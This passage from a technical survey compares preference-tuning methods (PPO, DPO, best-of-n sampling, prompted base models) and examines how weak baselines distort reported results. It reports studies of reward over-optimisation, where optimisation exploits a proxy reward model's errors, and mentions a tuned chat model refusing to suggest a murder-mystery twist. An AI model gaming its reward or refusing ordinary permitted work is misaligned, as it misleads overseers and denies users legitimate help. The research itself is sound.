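| DPO against the dataset's preferred responses | 55 | 21 | 24 | 65.5% |
| PPO against SFT | 58 | 29 | 13 | 72.5% |
| DPO against SFT | 53 | 31 | 16 | 68.5% |
| PPO against DPO | 42 | 28 | 30 | 56.0% |

If only wins are counted, PPO leads DPO by 2 points against the dataset's responses, by 5 against the SFT model and by 12 head to head. A researcher could therefore make the gap look small or large by choosing which comparison to report.

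These three gaps are in different units. In a direct match, every win for one model is a loss for the other, so the 12-point gap counts each advantage twice. If ties count as half a win, PPO won 56% of the direct comparisons, 6 points above parity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the results against the dataset's responses imply that PPO should beat DPO about 52% of the time, and the results against the SFT model imply about 55%. With 100 prompts, the direct result has a standard error of about 4 points, so the three comparisons agree well, but they are also compatible with no difference between PPO and DPO.

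Human raters favored PPO by a slightly larger margin. PPO won 45% of comparisons, DPO won 29%, and 26% were ties, which gives PPO a 58% win rate if each tie counts as half a win. The human raters agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 60% of the time.

DPO achieved 42% of PPO's improvement over the SFT model when measured by the reward model's scores, but about 80% when measured by GPT-4's verdicts, converted to log-odds. One possible reason is that PPO trains against a reward model, and that model and the one used for scoring may both reward some qualities that GPT-4 doesn't.

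### Did DPO get the same care?

Xu and colleagues had strengthened PPO so much that a fair comparison required a well-tuned DPO. They did some tuning, trying several batch sizes for DPO and reporting the best, and testing β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for both methods.

On dialogue, DPO's best score across the three values of β was 0.611, below PPO's worst of 0.629, so β clearly doesn't explain DPO's lower score. But the researchers list only one learning rate for DPO, the default from the 2023 paper. PPO also got the three design changes, up to 16 passes through the data, and selection of the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They describe no checkpoint selection for DPO. DPO therefore seems to have been tuned slightly less than PPO. More even tuning might have narrowed PPO's lead in reward somewhat, though a gap of 0.1 is a lot to close by changing the learning rate alone.

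The programming results are harder to interpret, because there the DPO models fail the check against their own starting point. APPS has test cases but no preference pairs, so the researchers used an iterated form of DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, the tests sorted them into correct and incorrect, and a stored solution filled in when none was correct. At three model sizes, the share of introductory problems solved was:

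| Model | SFT | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Iterated DPO scored below SFT at every model size, and PPO scored slightly below SFT at 7B despite all the improvements. On CodeContests, a model trained with ordinary DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs solved no problems and wrote many meaningless snippets. Under the same rules, in which the model writes 1,000 programs and submits ten, the SFT model that DPO started from solved 15.2% of problems and PPO solved 22.4%.

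A score of zero shows that a standard DPO recipe can fail badly on this kind of data, but it is a poor measure of how far PPO is ahead of DPO in general. If a DPO paper had reported a PPO baseline that solved nothing, readers would rightly have suspected the baseline.

### Why DPO may struggle with unfamiliar data

Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such failures. DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs, so it may leave the probabilities of all other responses poorly controlled. Their example has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the data contains one comparison, which the first response wins. If the trained model gives the first response probability a and the second b, the loss is

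$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches its minimum when b is 0, for any positive a. A model that gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 is therefore optimal under DPO. PPO can't reach this solution, because the KL penalty for producing the third response is infinite.

The example is somewhat artificial as a proof, because Rafailov and colleagues' own theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every response some positive probability, as language models do in practice. If the third response had even a tiny probability, a reward model that gave it far too high a reward could lead PPO to the same bad solution. The practical point still holds. PPO samples responses from the model during training, so the KL penalty applies to those responses, while DPO trains only on the stored pairs. In a toy problem with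 eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data.

An experiment on safety data supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Starting from an SFT model trained on general instructions, PPO gave safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. When they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses from the same dataset, DPO rose to 71.8%. PPO's safety had almost no room to improve, though its responses became more helpful. Starting both methods from an SFT model unrelated to the preference data therefore puts DPO at a particular disadvantage.

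The choice of training pairs mattered even more, and it complicates the claim by Xu and colleagues that "PPO consistently outperforms DPO across all experiments". Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised DPO's safety to 80.8%. Also removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. In their main safety comparison, the researchers compared this last DPO model with a PPO model trained on all the pairs, and concluded that PPO's responses were more helpful. An appendix shows that when PPO was trained on the same reduced data, it was less helpful than DPO (−8.04 against −2.86 on the evaluation model's scale) and very slightly less safe (94.9% against 95.8%), although DPO started from a safer model. With only safety left to learn from, PPO had learned to refuse many questions altogether, whereas on the complete data it was far better.

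### A comparison on equal data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods on a wider range of abilities. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for both. They averaged scores on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

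PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. It was better at coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that reports win rates against a fixed model, PPO led by an average of 3.4 points. Reporting only that benchmark would have made PPO's advantage look about five times as large.

PPO takes a lot of compute, so the researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples. In a separate experiment, they had also trained DPO on the complete datasets. The table shows both sets of results together. The SFT model scored 56.8.

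| Preference data | DPO, equal data | PPO, equal data | DPO, complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | same as equal data |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | same as equal data |

On all three datasets that the researchers had to cut, DPO with the complete data scored slightly higher than PPO with the reduced data. Equal data is the right condition for comparing two algorithms, but a developer with a fixed amount of compute may get better results from the method that needs less of it, because that method can use more examples. These differences are half a point or less, so they are weak evidence, as is PPO's lead of 0.1 on the Anthropic dialogues.

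The Chatbot Arena row shows why it is useful to compare both methods with the SFT model they started from, even when both work well on other data. PPO beat DPO by 1.2 points on this data, as it did on UltraFeedback, so without the SFT score the two wins would look equally valuable. On UltraFeedback, both methods improved the SFT model considerably. On the Arena data, both made it worse, mainly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

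The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO models trained on equal amounts of data differed by up to 6.3 points. Unlike DPO, PPO can use a larger reward model. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised PPO's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 53% to 58%, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

### A PPO baseline that lost to its own SFT model

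Weak PPO baselines still appeared after 2023. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, proposed reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which combines DPO and PPO. In standard PPO, the reward model scores the finished response and the algorithm assigns this score to the last token only. RTO first trains a DPO model, then takes the ratio of its probability for each token to the reference policy's. The logarithm of this ratio becomes a reward for the token, so PPO gets feedback throughout the response.

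In the paper's first version, from April 2024, the researchers trained models on Anthropic's dialogue data and compared them in pairs. They used GPT-4 to judge the models on 100 prompts, and also compared them using a separate reward model.

| Comparison | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate, reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| RTO against PPO | 61% | 60.0% |
| RTO against SFT | 56% | 62.9% |
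| RTO against DPO | 51% | 55.6% |
| PPO against SFT | 42% | 51.3% |

GPT-4 judged PPO the weakest of RTO's three opponents, and PPO lost to the SFT model it started from. RTO's 61% win rate over PPO therefore exaggerates what the new method achieved. GPT-4 found practically no improvement over DPO. The reward model rated PPO and SFT about equal, so a reader who saw only those scores would have had less reason to suspect a problem with the PPO baseline.

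On Reddit summaries the PPO baseline did no better, winning 41% of the time against its SFT model. With 100 prompts, neither result is conclusive on its own, since they are 1.6 and 1.8 standard errors below 50%. Pooled, they are about 2.4 standard errors below 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The appendix lists one PPO configuration for each task.

Open-source PPO's poor results are at least as likely to come from its settings as from getting one reward per response, the cause Zhong and colleagues suggest. The single reward can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues also gave PPO one score per response, and their PPO model won 58 comparisons and lost 13 against its SFT model.

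In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues argued, as Zhong and colleagues report, that PPO isn't the best fit for RLHF because the reward applies to the whole response and the token the model picks fully determines its next state. They favoured REINFORCE-style methods, based on an older and simpler algorithm that raises the probability of a sampled response in proportion to its reward. If they are right, even a well-tuned PPO may not be the strongest reinforcement learning method to compare with DPO, so a win over PPO can't establish that DPO beats reinforcement learning in general.

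### The revised comparison of 2025

Zhong and colleagues published a revision in February 2025 with a much stronger PPO baseline. They switched to Llama-3-8B and the UltraFeedback data, and applied reward and advantage normalisation. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which report win rates against a fixed model. The scores below include each benchmark's correction for length or style.

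| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| SimPO | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |

In the revision, PPO now comfortably beats its SFT model and also beats DPO on both benchmarks. The model, data and evaluation changed along with PPO's settings, so we can't attribute the improvement to tuning alone. An appendix still contains the summarisation experiment in which PPO lost to SFT.

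The abstract reports that RTO outperforms PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. This is accurate, but PPO was not the strongest rival on that benchmark. RTO leads SimPO, a variant of DPO, by 1.5 points there. On Arena-Hard, PPO was the strongest rival, and RTO leads it by 4.1 points.

The 2025 figures also fit the earlier evidence about when each method does better. PPO led DPO in this chat setting by 2 to 3 points after the corrections for length and style, and by less in uncorrected win rates (12.9% against 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.6% against 13.8% on Arena-Hard). This suggests that a competent PPO run tends to be modestly better than DPO in ordinary conversation, and that more data or a better variant of DPO can make up the difference. PPO's large leads come from programming and from the complete safety data, where DPO had to learn from stored responses unlike the model's own.

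## Best-of-n sampling as the opponent

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses. Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 as a baseline on dialogue because they had no working PPO model, but best-of-n is useful even when one is available. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate in advance how often it beats the model that supplies the responses, usually the SFT model. That win rate gives a standard for judging a trained model, although researchers disagree about whether the comparison is fair.

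### The win rate over the starting model

Suppose the judge is the same reward model that picks the winner, and no two responses get the same score. Best-of-n plays against a single response from the model it samples from. Between them, the two sides have drawn n + 1 responses from one model, and each is equally likely to be the best of the lot. Best-of-n loses only if the single response is the best, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). Its win rate is therefore

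$$\mathrm{WinRate} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

When the reward model also acts as the judge, best-of-n sampling beats a single sample from the same model with odds of n to one, so each doubling of n adds about 120 Elo points. This is true however good the reward model is, even if it scores responses at random.

The KL divergence from the starting model has a similar derivation. Let q be the share of the model's own responses that score below a given response. For ordinary samples, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by nq^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses it returns. The average of log q over those responses is −1/n, so

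$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that both formulas are upper bounds, though many earlier papers had treated the KL formula as exact. The true values fall below the bounds when the model is likely to produce the same response more than once, because a repeated response adds nothing to the search and can tie with its opponent. If no response has a probability above δ, the KL formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, and the win-rate formula, with ties counted as half a win, is too high by at most (n − 1)δ/2. Both errors are usually negligible for long answers because they vary so much.

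When answers are short, the bounds on KL divergence and win rate can be well above the true values. In the simplest example from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. However large n is, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The win rate can't exceed 75%, because the opponent also gives the good answer half the time, and a tie counts as half a win. At n = 4 the exact values are about 72% and 0.46 nats, against bounds of 80% and 0.64. Beirami and colleagues found a similar effect in Google's Gemma 9B, where the KL formula was already far too high at n of about 20 on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

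### The bar at equal KL

At a given KL divergence, hardly any policy could do better than best-of-n. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest possible win rate over the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(cq) and rescales, where a larger c means a stronger preference for high scorers. Its win rate W and KL divergence are

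$$W = \frac{1}{1-e^{-c}} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = cW - \log\frac{e^{c}-1}{c}$$

The last column of the table comes from solving these equations at best-of-n's own KL.

| n | Best-of-n win rate | KL in nats | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 89.0% |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 | 99.2% |

Best-of-n sampling sets a standard for a trained policy. If training has moved a model 3.86 nats from its starting point and the reward model scores its responses above the starting model's only 85% of the time, most of that movement did not raise the win rate.

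Judging RLHF by its win rate against best-of-n is slightly unfair, because the usual RLHF objective rewards a high average score, not a high win rate. A policy that raises a few responses from good to superb gains a lot of reward but very few wins. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n is the exact solution to the ordinary RLHF objective when the reward is, in essence, log q and β is 1/(n − 1), where q is a response's reward quantile under the reference policy. Since log q falls steeply near zero, best-of-n does more to avoid bad responses than to find exceptional ones. A perfectly trained RLHF policy could therefore lose to best-of-n on win rate at equal KL and still have the higher average reward.

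### When the judge is not the reward model

Models are not deployed to please their own reward models, and best-of-n is a weaker opponent when someone else judges. Suppose that the reward model's scores and the judge's opinions both follow a bell curve, and that the two agree on 75% of random pairs from the starting model. Best-of-4 would then beat a single response from the starting model about 71% of the time, compared with 80% when the reward model judges. Best-of-128 would win about 93% of the time instead of 99.2%. The win rates fall because best-of-n partly selects for responses that the reward model overrates.

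In that calculation, more samples always help, but by less and less. With real reward models, more samples can hurt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect without human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the ground truth and called it the "gold" model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

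The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both curves α sets the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n formula puts the peak at d = α/2β and the return to zero at twice that distance, so by four times the KL of the peak the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the corresponding figure is about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still predicted well. Larger proxies and more data both softened the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than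 chance.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, but its peak gold score was higher. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether a paper compares them at equal KL or at their peaks. The peaks are somewhat idealised, since the researchers could find them by checking the gold score at every stage. A developer who relies on human judges can't afford to check that often, and may stop too early or too late.

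A more recent experiment asks how far a given amount of preference data can take either approach. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The rule fitted both best-of-n and a policy that reweights responses by their reward. Once K passes log M, up to a constant, a larger n mostly exploits the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only about a tenth.

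Over-optimisation doesn't make best-of-n a poor method if n is chosen well. Earlier theory had found it suboptimal when the goal is a high average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, looked at win rate instead and assumed only that the reward model ranks most pairs of typical responses correctly. They proved that, under this assumption, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is as good as any method that draws samples from the starting model and scores them, though too large an n still does harm. The proof doesn't cover methods that change the model's weights, so it doesn't show whether training would do better.

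### WebGPT: 68% for search, 58% for training

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used human judges to compare best-of-n directly with reinforcement learning. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web and quoting what it finds. The OpenAI researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it both for PPO and for best-of-n.

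Judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, but preferred the PPO model's answers to the same baseline only 58% of the time. In log-odds, PPO achieved about 43% of the gain from best-of-64. The Bradley–Terry model implies that judges would prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61% of the time.

The 68% is far below the 98.5% that the formula gives for n = 64. On the bell-curve assumption, we would expect 68% if the reward model agreed with the judges on only about 59% of random pairs of answers from the model. Such low agreement is plausible because two answers from one model are often hard to tell apart. On the same assumption, best-of-4 would also have won about 58% of the time, so reinforcement learning helped roughly as much as picking the best of four samples per question.

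Nakano and colleagues offer several reasons why best-of-n did better than PPO. Web browsing is unpredictable, and with 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites before the results are compared. The reward model was trained mainly on answers produced by imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also needs tuning, which best-of-n does not. These reasons apply especially to WebGPT, so its result isn't a good guide to how the two methods compare on ordinary chat.

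The researchers also tuned the imitation baseline's number of training passes and sampling temperature, and this alone "closed much of the gap" they had first seen between the baseline and PPO. Without that tuning, they would have reported a much larger benefit from reinforcement learning.

The win rate also varied with the human opponent. The best-of-64 answers won 56% of comparisons with answers by the people who had written the demonstrations, and 69% of comparisons with the top-voted answers on Reddit. Nakano and colleagues consider the first comparison more meaningful, because the demonstrators had similar instructions and also cited sources. For the second, they removed the model's citations and hired new judges, who saw only minimal instructions.

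### Is it a fair opponent?

Whether it is fair to compare a trained model with best-of-n depends on which resource is held equal. Gui and colleagues call the comparison "not fully fair" because best-of-n needs n responses for every query and a trained model needs only one. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when people's preferences change, best-of-n needs only a new reward model, while a trained model needs retraining. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) adds that best-of-n performs remarkably well even at small n, where the extra computation is modest.

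The appropriate opponent depends on how many responses each side may generate. If each may generate only one, the opponent is the starting model without best-of-n. If each may generate 64, the trained model should get best-of-64 as well. Nakano and colleagues found that PPO followed by best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone. PPO had made the model's answers less varied, which left best-of-n less to choose from, and both steps optimized for the same reward model. PPO therefore helped when the budget allowed one answer per question but added almost nothing when it allowed many, a difference that a single win rate for "the benefit of reinforcement learning" would hide.

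Extra compute can also go toward a larger model instead of more samples. WebGPT's most efficient configurations were best-of-4 for the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion model and best-of-64 for the 175-billion model. Some sampling was worthwhile at every size, but beyond a point a larger model was a better use of compute.

Comparing methods at the same KL divergence from the original model shows which one gains more for a given amount of drift. This matters if drift damages abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. But as Gao and colleagues argue, KL is a poor measure of how hard two different methods have optimised. Training can change a model's phrasing in ways that add KL without affecting the reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

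Matching best-of-n to a fine-tuned policy's KL becomes impractical when that KL is high. The highest PPO target in the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues was 12 nats, and best-of-n would need about 440,000 samples per prompt to reach it. Best-of-n looks efficient partly because the number of samples required keeps it at low KL.

Preference fine-tuning adds compute once, during training, while best-of-n sampling adds it on every query, so which method uses less in total depends on the number of queries. OpenAI used 60 petaflop/s-days for the RLHF stage of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 200-token response from that model takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, and the RLHF compute could have generated about 74 million such responses. Best-of-4 generates three extra responses per query, so its added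 compute exceeds that of the RLHF stage after about 25 million queries. For best-of-64, this happens after about 1.2 million.

These rough figures leave out prompt processing and response scoring, and they assume equal quality. Still, a popular chatbot would pass either threshold quickly, while a research team that evaluates 500 prompts with best-of-64 generates only 32,000 responses. The compute needed to run best-of-n is therefore a weak reason to leave it out of a paper, where it helps show whether a training run made full use of its reward model.

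### The same reward model can suit one method and not the other

When a fine-tuned model loses to best-of-n, the cause may be the reward model rather than bad training settings, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. RLHF with the same reward model can be extremely slow.

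The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If a reward model gave the best of four responses 0.501 and the others 0.500, best-of-n would still find it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model in proportion to the differences between scores, so nearly equal scores produce almost no learning signal. Razin and colleagues measure how close the scores are with the reward variance, which is their spread over responses the model is likely to give. They show that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3.

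They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixes of the language model's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their ranking. They normalised all the scores to one scale and trained the language model with RLOO, a REINFORCE-style method.

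| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

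The reward model that ranked responses perfectly but had its scores squeezed together raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to show that a perfect ranker can still raise reward slowly. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

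With the reward model whose scores are squeezed together, best-of-n would be almost impossible for a short RLHF run to beat. With a high-variance reward model of middling accuracy, RLHF would look much more competitive. A comparison that uses one reward model for both methods therefore can't show which is better in general. Choosing a reward model with a high benchmark score doesn't solve the problem, because these benchmarks usually measure accuracy rather than variance.

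The table also shows why the 59% agreement estimated for WebGPT is plausible. The model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was right on 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs, but on only 58.7% of pairs from the model it was supposed to improve, and best-of-n has to choose among that model's responses.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

If the only objection to best-of-n is the compute it uses at inference, one can try to train a model to give best-of-n's answers on the first attempt. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses. Meta did this for Llama 2, and a later benchmark of seventeen algorithms also includes it.

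Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, draws n responses to each prompt and trains on both the best and the worst. It combines imitation of the best response with a DPO-like loss on the pair, and uses the known formula for the best-of-n distribution to set how far apart the probabilities of the two responses should be. The researchers tested it with n = 8 on Anthropic's dialogue data and plotted win rate against average response length. Best-of-8 sampling had a very high win rate and barely changed the length. BoNBoN came close to it, with a much higher win rate than other training methods that had changed the length as little. Those methods reached similar win rates only by changing the length considerably more.

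BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, minimises the divergence between the trained model and the best-of-n distribution. KL divergence is not symmetric, and both directions have weaknesses. One makes the model cover everything best-of-n might return, including rare responses. The other, which *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* uses alone, lets the model concentrate on a few responses. BOND uses a weighted average of the two. On news summaries with n = 8, an equal mix brought the model close to the best-of-8 distribution in both directions, and raised its typical score quantile about as much as the second direction did alone.

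These models stop improving once they have learned to imitate best-of-n, and they stop sooner when n is small. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating the process. Best-of-2 applied to a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, so seven perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-128, with no more than two samples per prompt in each round. In practice, they replace separate rounds with a slowly moving target. On Gemma 7B, the moving-target version reached a better trade-off between reward and KL than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. Google used this version to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

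The imitation results suggest that most of the gap between a trained model and best-of-n is avoidable. A single-sample model can get close to best-of-8, so a conventional run that falls far short of it could probably have improved further. The evidence is weaker for large n. BOND's main comparisons are with other training methods rather than best-of-n itself, and they use the reward model's scores, which over-optimisation can inflate. A model that perfectly imitates best-of-128 will also favour the responses that the reward model overrates.

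## Prompted base models as the opponent

Best-of-n strengthens the starting model by spending compute on every query. A good prompt also strengthens it, using much less compute, and works even on a base model that has had no fine-tuning. A base model often fails to answer a question given without other prompting, so part of any tuned model's advantage is that it answers at all. In 2022, a carefully chosen prompt for GPT-3 considerably reduced InstructGPT's win rate. Since 2023, several teams have put much more work into the prompt, and some report that the prompted base model beats its tuned version.

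### Examples retrieved for each question

Most of these teams use in-context learning. The prompt contains questions with good answers, and the model continues the pattern without changing its weights. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, tried this on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open base model. For each test question, a search program picked about nine similar questions from a pool of 9,716, each with an answer by GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 then compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of the time with no examples, 62.9% with random examples and 78.4% with retrieved ones. Llama-2-chat, which Meta made from the same base model using SFT and RLHF, won 84.1%.

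The remaining gap between the prompted base model and Llama-2-chat depended on the opponent. With ties counted as half a win, the base model's win rate was 3.5 points lower against text-davinci-003 and 17 points lower against ChatGPT, a much stronger opponent. The gap also roughly tripled when measured in log-odds, so the win-rate scale doesn't explain the difference. The base model also had some indirect help from preference fine-tuning, because a preference-tuned model wrote the example answers.

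### How URIAL works

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced the retrieved examples with a fixed prompt. To find out what tuning changes, they first had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked how highly the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "sorry" and safety disclaimers. The researchers concluded that tuning mainly teaches a manner of answering, which a prompt might supply instead.

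This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, at each position, the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far, so it was already on course for a good answer. Changing a few tokens near the start can determine whether a model answers a question at all.

The resulting method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), builds its prompt as follows:

1. A system text, adapted from the one for Llama-2-chat, introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. It asks for helpful, detailed, engaging and harmless answers, and allows the assistant to decline controversial questions.
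2. Three fixed questions follow, each with a model answer. They ask how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are.
3. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style. Two of them open with a greeting, give a numbered list and end with a friendly closing. The answer about torture declines politely and suggests seeking guidance or going to the authorities.
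4. The user's question comes last, in the same format as the examples, and the base model continues the document by writing an answer.

The system text and examples take up 1,011 tokens. They are the same for every query, so a server can process them once and reuse the result.

Lin and colleagues assembled a test set, just-eval-instruct, of 1,000 prompts from existing collections. GPT-4 graded responses to 800 ordinary prompts on a 1-to-5 scale for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT graded responses to the other 200, which were harmful or provocative, for safety. The scores below are averages over the six qualities.

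| Base model | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version | Training of the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | SFT and RLHF |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | SFT |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | SFT and RLHF |

URIAL's larger win, on Mistral, is no evidence about preference fine-tuning, because the tuned model it beat had only been through SFT. Its win on Llama-2-70B is more relevant, but it is small and reflects the combined effect of SFT and preference fine-tuning.

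On a sample of 100 prompts, human judges called 71% of the Mistral comparisons and 75% of the Llama-2-70B comparisons ties. If each tie counts as half a win, URIAL's win rate is about 56% for Mistral and 54% for Llama-2-70B. Without ties, the rates are about 69% and 66%.

The set-up also favoured the base models slightly. They ran with a repetition penalty, which discourages reusing tokens, and the tuned models ran without one. The tuned models had their developers' recommended system prompts, which the researchers acknowledge may make them overcautious. In one example, Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. The researchers designed URIAL's prompt deliberately but made no comparable effort for the tuned models.

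### The prompt as a setting to tune

Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on Llama-2-7B, so one can calculate how far its RLHF version leads under each.

| Prompt for the base model | Base model's score | Lead of the RLHF version |
|---|---|---|
| Question in a simple template | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Examples with plain answers | 3.18 | 1.29 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.72 | 0.75 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.33 | 0.14 |
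| URIAL, eight examples | 4.37 | 0.10 |

The tuned model is the same in every row, yet its reported advantage falls by more than 90% as the base model's prompt changes. The prompt is therefore a setting of the baseline, and a paper that tunes its own method but prompts the base model carelessly has a tuning asymmetry. With three URIAL examples, nearly all of the base model's remaining deficit is in safety, where it scores 4.29 and the RLHF model scores a perfect 5. The base model is slightly ahead on helpfulness.

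Automatic prompt search can compete with training. *GEPA* (2025) describes a program that revises prompts after analyzing their failures. Across six tasks, it outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

### The reply on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more base models, including GPT-4's. It used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up, from 1 to 10.

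| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
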